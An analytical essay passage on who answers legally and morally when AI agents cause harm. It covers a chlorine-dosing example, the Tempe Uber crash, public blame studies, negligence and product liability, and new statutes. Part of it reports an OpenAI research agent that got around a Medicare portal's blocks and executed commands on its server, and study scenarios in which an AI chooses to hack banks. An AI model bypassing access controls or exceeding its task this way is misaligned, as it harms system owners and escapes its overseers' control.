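The engineers would argue about the last row, which shows how an actor can be a cause of a harm without having failed at anything. By the NESS test, the operator was a cause because he did not override the agent. But the reading in front of him was normal, and if O-1 only required him to watch it, he did his task and his label does not change.

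Like Porter and colleagues, Ryan and colleagues start from the premise that AI systems have no agency, so an analyst cannot use the diagrams to find out whether an agent might be answerable. But the premise is useful in practice, because an analyst who reaches the agent can't stop there and has to look for the people who chose it, trained it or gave it the task.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) takes a very different approach. It applies Burgess's Promise Theory, a theory of cooperation between independent agents, which starts from the premise that no agent can make promises on behalf of another. The receiver of a service always chooses whether to accept it, so responsibility lies with the receiver. An AI agent that acts on bad advice from a language model is therefore responsible for accepting the advice, and the agent's owner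 has the ultimate responsibility for the agent. Burgess thinks the law should extend to advanced agents when nobody can trace a decision to a particular person, and imagines that people may treat AI agents first as artifacts, then as minors and only much later as responsible individuals.

His principle usefully draws attention to the plant agent's acceptance of a reading it could have doubted. But he also gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. The water plant's end users are the households, who had no way to measure the chlorine and no other water supply. Being able to refuse in principle is too weak a reason to hold people responsible when they have no information and no alternative.

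Ryan and colleagues also use the diagrams before anything has gone wrong. One example is a program that helps doctors predict which diabetes patients are at high risk of complications, such as a heart attack, within six months. The training records contained about 20 times as many patients from less deprived areas as from more deprived ones, and about 15% of the data on the more deprived patients was missing, compared with 5% for the others. No one had the task of collecting data for training, since clinics had kept the records to treat patients. In the revised diagram, the developer has the new task of compensating for the bias.

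The researchers concede that nobody can firmly trace a particular bad prediction to the missing data, because the model's workings are opaque. This is also a difficulty for the NESS test. At the plant, simple arithmetic shows what an accurate sensor would have changed, but engineers would have to retrain the model to find out whether better data would have changed one patient's prediction. No one has yet tried the diagrams on a real safety case, although experts who discussed them with the researchers reacted favourably.

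### The Tempe crash

Ryan and colleagues test their method on a death that led to a criminal case. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system it was still developing. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

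The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

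| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

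Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never built a record of someone walking steadily across the road, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, without alerting the driver, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid a collision completely. It could not, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

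These design choices affected the outcome. The Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Full braking at that rate from 43 mph takes about 21 metres, and the car travelled roughly 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. This rough calculation leaves out the time the brakes need to take hold, but it suggests that immediate full braking would have stopped the car or made the impact much slower. Uber's rules for emergencies therefore pass the NESS test, at least if the outcome is defined as a collision at 39 mph rather than as any contact.

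The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision.

It also found that Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely. People who supervise automation that usually works tend to stop watching it, and Uber had no effective measures against this. The company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

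The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency; the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

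By the NESS test, the probable cause and the contributing factors are equally causes, provided that each was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Singling out one as the probable cause is a judgement about importance. A STAMP analyst would object to it, although most of the report's findings concern Uber's organisation. The board does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports from being used as evidence in civil suits for damages.

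In their first model of the crash, Ryan and colleagues give the driving system the task of warning of a collision. The driver has to watch for potential collisions and intervene, and Uber has to analyse the risks, train the driver and check that she is paying attention. Uber also has a moral obligation to maintain a just safety culture, in which people can report problems without fear, and other road users have to help prevent accidents. The second model draws on the accident report, other studies and press reports of the prosecution.

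| Actor | Failed task or unsafe act | Label | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Late warning* | Cause only | None, as it is not a legal person |
| Safety driver | Insufficient monitoring, late intervention | Answerable, and criminally liable | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 |
| Uber | Insufficient risk assessment | Answerable | Prosecutors said in 2019 that it was not criminally liable, and it settled with the victim's family without admitting liability |
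| Pedestrian | Unsafe crossing | Cause | None, as she died |

The regulator in the first model is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency. Companies could voluntarily submit safety assessments to it. The NTSB recommended making these assessments mandatory and evaluating them, but of the two authorities, it listed only the state's transport department among the contributing factors. Arizona had no process for approving tests on the basis of safety and still had none when the report came out. Ryan and colleagues report no legal proceedings against either authority.

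Of the actors in the table, only the safety driver was convicted of a crime, which raises the worry that she became a liability sink. Ryan and colleagues regret the settlement because a trial could have tested who is civilly liable when such a system kills someone. They also point out that a company may settle partly to keep a court from examining its operations.

Their label for Uber is also of limited use, because it presents the company as one institution. The accident report does not name the people who made the company's decisions. Ryan and colleagues call this an instance of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to establish who is responsible. Even the people who decided to discard an object's earlier positions and to include the one-second pause might have some defence, since staff had been under pressure to deliver and had felt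 discouraged from raising safety concerns.

Calling the driving system a cause could also lead to a responsibility gap. If Uber's engineers had taken every reasonable precaution and the classifier had still failed, the system would have been a cause, but perhaps nobody would have been answerable for its failure. In Tempe, investigators found many precautions that Uber had not taken, so the crash is not such a case. Afterward, the company made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and allowed it to brake as hard as its limits permit to lessen the impact of a collision it cannot avoid.

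### Whom people blame

Engineers can follow the relabelling rule, but jurors and newspaper readers don't know it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how ordinary people assign cause and blame when an AI system is one link in a causal chain. Their judgments matter in law because courts often rely on common sense to decide which of many conditions counts as the cause.

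Five online studies recruited 689 people from the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a user, Henry Brown, interacts with a widely used AI system and someone hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the hack, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also said how likely the hack would have been without that party's contribution.

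In the first study, with 50 participants, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. On average, participants rated the AI 80 for cause and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for Brown. The second study, with 159 participants, varied how much the AI decided. The third, with 160, reversed the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

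| Scenario | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack, AI carries it out | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hack, Brown carries it out | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, Brown chooses to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

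When one party wanted the hack and the other didn't, participants mostly held the one who chose it responsible, whether that was Brown or the AI. When both took part in the crime, participants held Brown more responsible, whichever role he had. Brown also got more blame than the AI for the same choice to hack (94 versus 74).

Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains much of this, since people may see an AI that follows an order as a tool of the person who gave it. But the first two rows differ in more than autonomy. Brown is a criminal in the first and makes an innocent request in the second, which alone could explain why his blame falls from 87 to 50. The second and third rows are a better comparison in this respect, and there the AI's extra autonomy made no significant difference.

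In the first row, the participants thought the hack about equally unlikely without Brown's order and without the AI's work, yet they rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause. They apparently considered intention and wrongdoing when judging cause, which is nothing like the NESS test. They were also quite willing to blame an AI, which under the York rule can only be a cause.

The fourth study, with another 160 recruits, added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had found in tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer at 78 as a cause, not significantly below the criminal Brown at 86 and well above the AI at 54. They also thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. In the other version, the developer had skipped adequate tests, and Brown had made an innocent request and gone shopping.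 Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes in this version. Mentioning the developer lowered Brown's ratings, significantly in the second version, but hardly changed the AI's.

The fifth study, also with 160 recruits, described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the hack itself, recruits rated the tool 78 for cause, the model 69 and Brown 25, compared with 51 for Brown when the story presented the AI as one thing. Describing a system in more parts may therefore make its user look less responsible for the same conduct, which a company's lawyer could use in practice.

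Carro and Lagnado take the developer's high ratings as evidence against the idea of a responsibility gap. The ratings do suggest that people won't blame only the machine when a company has cut corners. But a gap exists when nobody meets the conditions for blame or liability, and the public's wish to blame someone does not mean that anyone meets them. The developer in the stories had clearly done something wrong, so the ratings do not show how people would judge a careful developer.

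The results also have the usual limits of such studies, since participants rated short stories about a single kind of crime and had nothing at stake. In the second study, the reported group sizes add up to slightly more than the number recruited. The earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review is mixed. People blamed automated cars more than human drivers in some studies, but in another they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision about a farm.

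The chlorine agent resembles the AI in the second row of the table, since the utility set the goal and the agent chose the doses. But a jury might well blame the agent less than participants blamed the AI, because the agent was following a false reading, while the AI in the stories decided to commit a crime. The software firm, which let the sensor foul, is closer to the developer who skipped the tests. Participants saw that developer as about as much a cause of the harm as the AI that did the hacking.

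## How liability for an AI agent's failure reaches people and firms

Since no court can make the chlorine agent pay, the households' lawyer would look to sue the utility, the software firm or, at least in theory, the operator. Legal scholars disagree about how much new law she needs. Ulgen's *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI* distinguishes proposals to rely on existing rules, to create new wrongs for people and firms, and to make the AI system itself a legal person. Ulgen favours new rules based on human responsibility at every stage from design to use. A court hearing the overdose case tomorrow would have to begin with the existing rules, which vary between countries. The cases below are mostly English and American.

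### Negligence

A household that sues in negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. The harm must also fall within the scope of the duty, meaning it is the kind of harm the duty exists to prevent.

Duty is the easiest element to establish. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to consumers with whom it has no contract. A water utility is at least as close to the people who drink its water. The software firm never dealt with the households, but it knew that its agent would control what they drank, so a court would probably find that the firm owed them a duty too. The firm might reply that it expected the utility to check the agent's work, but that argument is rather weak because most of what the utility could see came from the sensor that the firm maintained.

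Breach depends on what a reasonable utility or software firm would have done. Under the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*.

The obvious precaution at the plant is the cap at 1.5 times the usual dose, with its test by hand. If false alarms from the cap would cost $3,000 a year in staff time, and the cap would cut the yearly chance of an overdose doing $2 million of harm from 1% to almost zero, then the cost of the precaution (*B*) is $3,000 and the expected harm without it (*PL*) is $20,000, so leaving out the cap was negligent. Courts rarely have such numbers, and English judges weigh the same considerations less formally. But the cap costs so little that the exact figures would hardly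 matter.

Causation is hard to prove because the household must show that the overdose would not have happened without the breach. The firm's failure to clean the sensor seems the most natural breach to allege, but most of the fouling happened in a single night. If the old deposits encouraged the new ones, cleaning the sensor the week before would have prevented the overdose. If something in the incoming water fouled the sensor that night, a clean sensor might also have failed.

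A hand test at the start of the shift might not have helped either. If the sensor then showed 0.8 of the true value, the sample would have contained 2.5 mg/L while the display showed 2, and the operator could have blamed the test kit for the difference. The missing cap is the better breach to allege, because a cap would have kept the water within the limit that night, whatever had fouled the sensor.

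Scope poses little difficulty for claims by the people who drank the water, because the limit on chlorine exists to protect them from illness. A café owner who closed for a day and lost her takings would have a much weaker claim, because English and American courts usually refuse damages in negligence for financial loss that does not follow from physical injury or property damage.

The agent's assigned role does not give the households anyone else to sue, but it affects what care the other parties had to take. A utility that lets software set every dose unattended has to choose, test and supervise it more carefully than one that uses the same software for advice. The list of responsibilities is also evidence that the utility and the firm knew the dose depended on the sensor, and that nobody had the job of comparing the two.

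### Product liability

In product liability, the household's case depends more on the product's condition than on its makers' conduct. Under strict forms of the rule, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Many American courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. The cap is such an alternative. The sensor is probably not defective, since sensors of its kind normally collect deposits and need cleaning. The defect is that the agent responds to a dirty sensor by adding chlorine without limit.

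The software firm might argue that software is not a product. Courts have been inconsistent on this question, partly because older laws were written for physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal court in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss the product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A dosing agent would be easier to classify as a product, because the households' claims would concern what it did to the water, not what it said.

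Here the assigned role can decide the case, because a product must be safe for its intended and foreseeable uses. The firm sold the agent to carry out A-1, so it has to answer for how the agent performs A-1 when the sensor is dirty. If the utility later added the valve on the outgoing main without telling the firm, a court would ask whether the firm should have foreseen that use. If the firm had sold the same software only to suggest doses to an operator who checked each one against a hand sample, the software might have been safe enough, and a utility that connected it directly to the pump would have been misusing it.

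### Vicarious liability

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If the operator had slept through an alarm, the households could sue the utility without proving that its managers had done anything wrong. English courts ask whether the relationship is employment or something close to it, and whether the wrong is closely connected with the work the person had authority to do. An AI agent that doses chlorine day and night on the utility's orders seems to meet both tests.

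The claim fails earlier, because the employer is liable only if someone else committed a wrong. The House of Lords applied this rule strictly in *ICI v Shatwell* (1964). Two brothers, both shotfirers, tested detonators without taking shelter, against regulations and their employer's instructions, and both were hurt. One sued the employer for the other's share of the fault. He lost because he had willingly taken the risk and so could not have sued his brother.

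The chlorine agent is not a legal person, so it has no legal duty to breach and commits no wrong for which the utility could be vicariously liable. If a human technician had carelessly raised the dose, the utility would be liable, but because software now does that job, the households have to show that the utility itself was at fault or rely on another legal basis.

Some scholars would remove the difference by treating the agent as if it were an employee. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites Anat Lior, who draws an analogy between AI and employees, and Mihailis Diamantis, who proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability for AI. Under such a rule, the agent's role would be central, since the court would ask whether the agent was doing the job it was given. Under present law, the agent's role is irrelevant to vicarious liability, but the operator's role still matters, because the utility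 is vicariously liable if he carelessly neglected O-1 or O-2.

The law has long dealt with harm by beings that cannot commit wrongs. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to tiger owners. He argued that an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible even though he did not intend what the tiger did. This is a negligence argument, but the common law is stricter and holds tiger owners liable even if they used a good lock.

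For animals that are not usually dangerous, English law makes the keeper's liability depend largely on whether the keeper knew of the particular animal's dangerous traits. This rule may suit the chlorine agent better than the rule for dangerous species, because the agent doses correctly nearly all the time and the firm's validation is supposed to reveal the conditions in which it doesn't. Courts have not extended either rule to software.

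### Agency law

Engineers and lawyers both use the word "agent", but in law agency is a relationship between two persons. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt quotes, the principal must show assent to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person must consent. The chlorine agent acts on the utility's behalf and under its control, but it is not a person and has not consented in any legal sense. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

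Kolt finds agency law useful as a guide to what goes wrong when someone delegates work. An agent may know things that its principal does not, go beyond its authority, serve other interests, or pass the work on to others. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, but doesn't specify which methods it may use or when it should ask for consent. Principals manage human agents through pay, monitoring and the threat of enforcement, but Kolt argues that these may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

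Agency law is mostly about when one person's acts bind another. If the chlorine agent ordered twenty drums of chlorine from a supplier, the utility would normally have to pay for them. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract for its user even if no human reviewed the order. The agent's role determines which orders the utility has allowed and which ones a supplier can reasonably rely on. The households did not rely on anything the agent said or signed, so agency law does little for them directly.

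A firm can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's function mattered because customers could reasonably rely on a tool meant to inform them.

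In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against a company whose software screened job applicants for employers. The judge reasoned that the company could be the employers' legal agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. By similar reasoning, the software firm, rather than its program, could be treated as the agent to which the utility delegated dosing. But this would not by itself make the utility liable, since a principal is not normally liable for physical harm caused by an independent contractor.

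### Duties that a firm cannot delegate

Under that rule about contractors, the utility might not be liable to the households if it chose a competent software firm that then neglected the sensor. Courts make an exception for some duties, where the holder can delegate the work but remains liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson that an independent contractor's staff supervised. The Supreme Court held that the school's duty to her was one it could not delegate. Lord Sumption gave five features of such cases:

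- The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant.
- An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care, and from it comes a positive duty to protect the claimant.
- The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs the duty.
- The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty.
- The third party has been negligent in performing that function.

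The households depend on the utility and have no say in whether it uses staff, contractors or software. But they are not in its care as a pupil is in a school's, so a court might refuse to extend the rule to them. The fifth feature is also a problem because it requires negligence by the third party. A careless failure by the software firm to maintain the sensor would satisfy it. If the firm had maintained the sensor properly and the agent had chosen a bad dose, nobody would have been negligent in performing the delegated function, because the agent cannot be negligent. The claim would then face the same difficulty that stops a claim of vicarious liability.

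Statutes can impose a duty without this weakness. Under England's Water Industry Act 1991, a company that supplies water unfit for human consumption through its pipes commits an offence unless it can show, among other things, that it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. The prosecution does not have to identify who made the mistake. In the Camelford incident of 1988, a relief driver delivering for a supplier tipped about 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a treatment works in Cornwall, and it reached the public supply. When residents sued, the water company accepted liability to them for breach of statutory duty, so they did not have to prove that it was responsible for the driver.

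This route to liability is the same whether a driver, a contractor or an AI agent added the chemical. But the agent's role may matter to the due diligence defence, because a utility would have to show that it acted sensibly in giving the agent that role and in how it supervised the agent.

The role also matters between the utility and the software firm. Their contract may require the firm to reimburse the utility if F-2 is not done, or limit how much the firm has to pay. These terms decide which of the two finally pays, but the households are not parties to the contract and can sue whichever firm wronged them. If neither firm was careless and no strict liability rule applies, the households bear the loss. Ulgen calls a similar outcome a "permissive" model of AI liability, in which society absorbs the harm and no particular person or firm is liable.

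### Laws that separate doing from answering

Several recent laws accept that a machine does the work and specify who is responsible for it. Ulgen distinguishes sanctions that punish a wrongdoer, compensate a victim or prevent a repetition, and these laws differ in which they provide. The last row of the table describes a proposal that never became law.

| Measure | What the machine does | Who answers | Status in late 2026 |
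|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Drives the car | The company that the government authorises for that car | Passed in May 2024. It needs further regulations, and the government's plan of 2025 was to finish them in the second half of 2027 |
| California AB 1777 | Breaks a traffic law | The manufacturer, which receives a notice | Operative since 1 July 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Causes a harm | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI, if otherwise liable | In force since 1 January 2026 |
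| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Causes harm through a defect | The manufacturer, and sometimes importers and others in the supply chain | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive | Produces a harmful output after somebody's fault | The person or firm at fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The British Act goes furthest in separating the two. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if a company becomes its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to meet its obligations, and it must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally. Unusually for a statute, the Act treats the vehicle itself as committing a traffic infraction, but only the company faces the consequences. The government can require it to correct the problem or make redress, and can fine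 it. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information, and the manager it nominated to answer for that information can be guilty too.

Under the Act, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but must take over when the car issues a valid demand to do so. This immunity would not have helped the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after the Tempe crash, because the Act treats a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and that was her job. The operator at the water plant has the same job under O-1, so a British-style rule for chemical plants would protect him only if the utility stopped relying on him to watch the dose.

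A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs payment to crash victims. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must first compensate the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

California's AB 1777 addresses a smaller problem, which is that police issue traffic tickets to drivers and so have no one to ticket when a driverless car breaks the rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which it must report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Unlike an ordinary fine, the notice is useful mainly because it alerts the department, which decides whether the company may keep operating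 its cars, to patterns of violations. In Ulgen's terms, this is a sanction aimed at prevention.

AB 316 is the most relevant of these laws to the water plant because it is not limited to vehicles. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not plead that it "autonomously caused" the harm. If the water plant were in California, neither the utility nor the software firm could escape liability by arguing that the agent chose the doses by itself.

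The law does not make them liable, however. The households still have to prove their case, and the defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It may be hard to tell the forbidden defence from the permitted evidence. A defendant cannot argue that the agent, not the defendant, made the decision, but can argue that no competent engineer could have foreseen what the agent would do. If the system is opaque, a defendant who would have liked to make the first argument may have grounds to make the second instead.

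Still, AB 316 prevents the bad inference that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer or user. Loris Degioanni, of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy starts with the tasks, credentials and tools that a human gives it, and that much of what looks like autonomy is the agent filling gaps in its instructions. If he is right, the developer or user often chose to give the agent its freedom to choose, so that freedom is a poor reason to excuse them.

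The EU's revised directive would help households in Europe claim against the software firm. It counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. When deciding whether the agent was defective, a court must consider its foreseeable use and the effect of any continued learning. The firm remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, so F-1, which requires validation after every update, would protect the firm as well as the public. The firm also cannot reduce what it owes the households by blaming a third party, such as an operator who failed to intervene, though it may be able to recover a share from that party afterwards.

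Households can rarely prove what went on inside a program. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, and if the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The firm can rebut these presumptions. Member states may let manufacturers escape liability for defects that the science of the time could not have detected, but this defence would not help the firm here, because engineers have long known that sensors get dirty.

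The directive does not cover careless use of AI. If treated water itself counts as a product, the utility might be liable as its manufacturer, whichever agent it chose. Otherwise the households have to prove the utility's fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. EU law therefore helps a household prove a claim against the firm that built the agent, but not a claim that the utility relied on the agent carelessly.

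### An answer without a penalty: the Medicare portal

All of these routes end in a sanction or payment, but answerability can come much sooner, as an incident in Australia shows. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's national health statistics institute, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

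The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the portal had been telling the agent "no" and that the agent had found a way around the blocks.

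OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Government staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. A brief for the responsible minister on 18 September described the incident as low in impact and without regulatory implications. Albanese's office learned of the incident a day later, and he announced it on 24 September.

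OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the breach before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. When committee members asked why OpenAI had not told ministers directly, Kwon replied that staff had seen a technical problem and contacted their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports. He accepted that this reason was inadequate. He also said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

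Kwon had not broken into the portal, and nothing suggests that he sent the late email. He could still answer for both, because he spoke for a company whose decisions had led to them. When he offered an excuse for the delay and admitted that it was a poor one, he was answerable in Gardner's sense. He could answer less fully for the break-in. He could say that it was an accident, that it should not have happened, and that the company now monitored training in real time, but he could not justify the agent's choice to go around the blocks, since nobody at OpenAI had made it. He could instead defend or regret the company's decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards and with so little monitoring.

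No penalty followed. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not begun an investigation or prosecution because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics. HeadTopics also describes the agent as having broken no current law, but the government has been less definite. In October it was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law, and in November Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

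The offence that fits best is unauthorised access to restricted data under Australia's Criminal Code, which requires that a person intend to cause the access and know that he has no authority for it. A human researcher at OpenAI who had done what the agent did would probably have met both conditions. A company can commit the offence through an employee, agent or officer, but "agent" there presumably has its ordinary legal meaning of a person, and nobody has shown that any human at OpenAI knew the access was unauthorised. American prosecutors would face a similar obstacle, according to experts the Los Angeles Times consulted after other AI agents hacked companies. A civil claim for negligence would also be weak, because it requires damage and Albanese described the direct consequences as minor.

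The government now plans to attach penalties to the duty to answer. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, and both said they would welcome a legal requirement (Jose, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Reuters). The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Under such a law, a company that stayed silent for 83 days about its agent's break-in could be liable for that silence, even if the break-in was not a crime.

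Some of this is less settled than the announcement suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the review's third recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting, and the government has not published the findings behind it. HeadTopics reports that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a company that expects punishment whenever it reports has a reason not to look for breaches. Kwon agreed at the hearing that this breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written. Officials also wanted control over disclosure. Documents the government tabled on 23 November show that the Medicare agency's security chief intended to ask OpenAI not to make the breach public without mutual agreement.

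The review also recommends that the government consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been criminally liable if someone associated with it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that its managers wanted the bribe. Under the proposed AI offence, they similarly wouldn't have to find a guilty mind behind the agent's act, and liability would depend on the company's precautions instead.

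The wording does not fit the water plant well. If the software firm had trained its own model, the offence could apply to it, and leaving out a cheap cap would be strong evidence that it had not taken reasonable steps. But suppliers of this kind often build on a model from a larger company, which may never have heard of the plant. That company would then be the model's developer, and the offence might not cover the firm that connected the model to a single sensor or the utility that put it in charge of the pump.

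## Whether there can be a duty without liability

None of these legal routes requires the AI agent itself to owe anybody anything. A court looks for a person or firm that broke a duty or sold a defective product, and it treats the agent as the thing that went wrong. Yet the water plant's engineers still list A-1, keeping the chlorine within the limits, as the agent's own responsibility. A critic might call this incoherent, using the following argument:

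1. To have a duty is to be answerable for its breach.
2. An AI agent cannot be answerable.
3. So what an AI agent holds is a specification and not a duty.

A specification states what something must do to count as working properly. If the dosing pump delivers less chlorine than its specification requires, it is defective but has wronged nobody. In the critic's view, A-1 is also a specification, but for a more complicated machine.

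The conclusion follows only if "answerable" means the same thing in both premises. It can mean liable or, as in Gardner's account, a proper target of a demand for reasons. If it means liable, the second premise is plainly true of the chlorine agent under present law, but the first is not obvious. If it means a proper target of such a demand, the first premise is hard to deny, but the second is not obvious.

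### Obligation without sanction

John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist, held that laws are commands and that to have a duty is to be liable to a sanction for disobeying one. On his theory, there can be no duty without liability to a sanction. Hart argued against this theory in much of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

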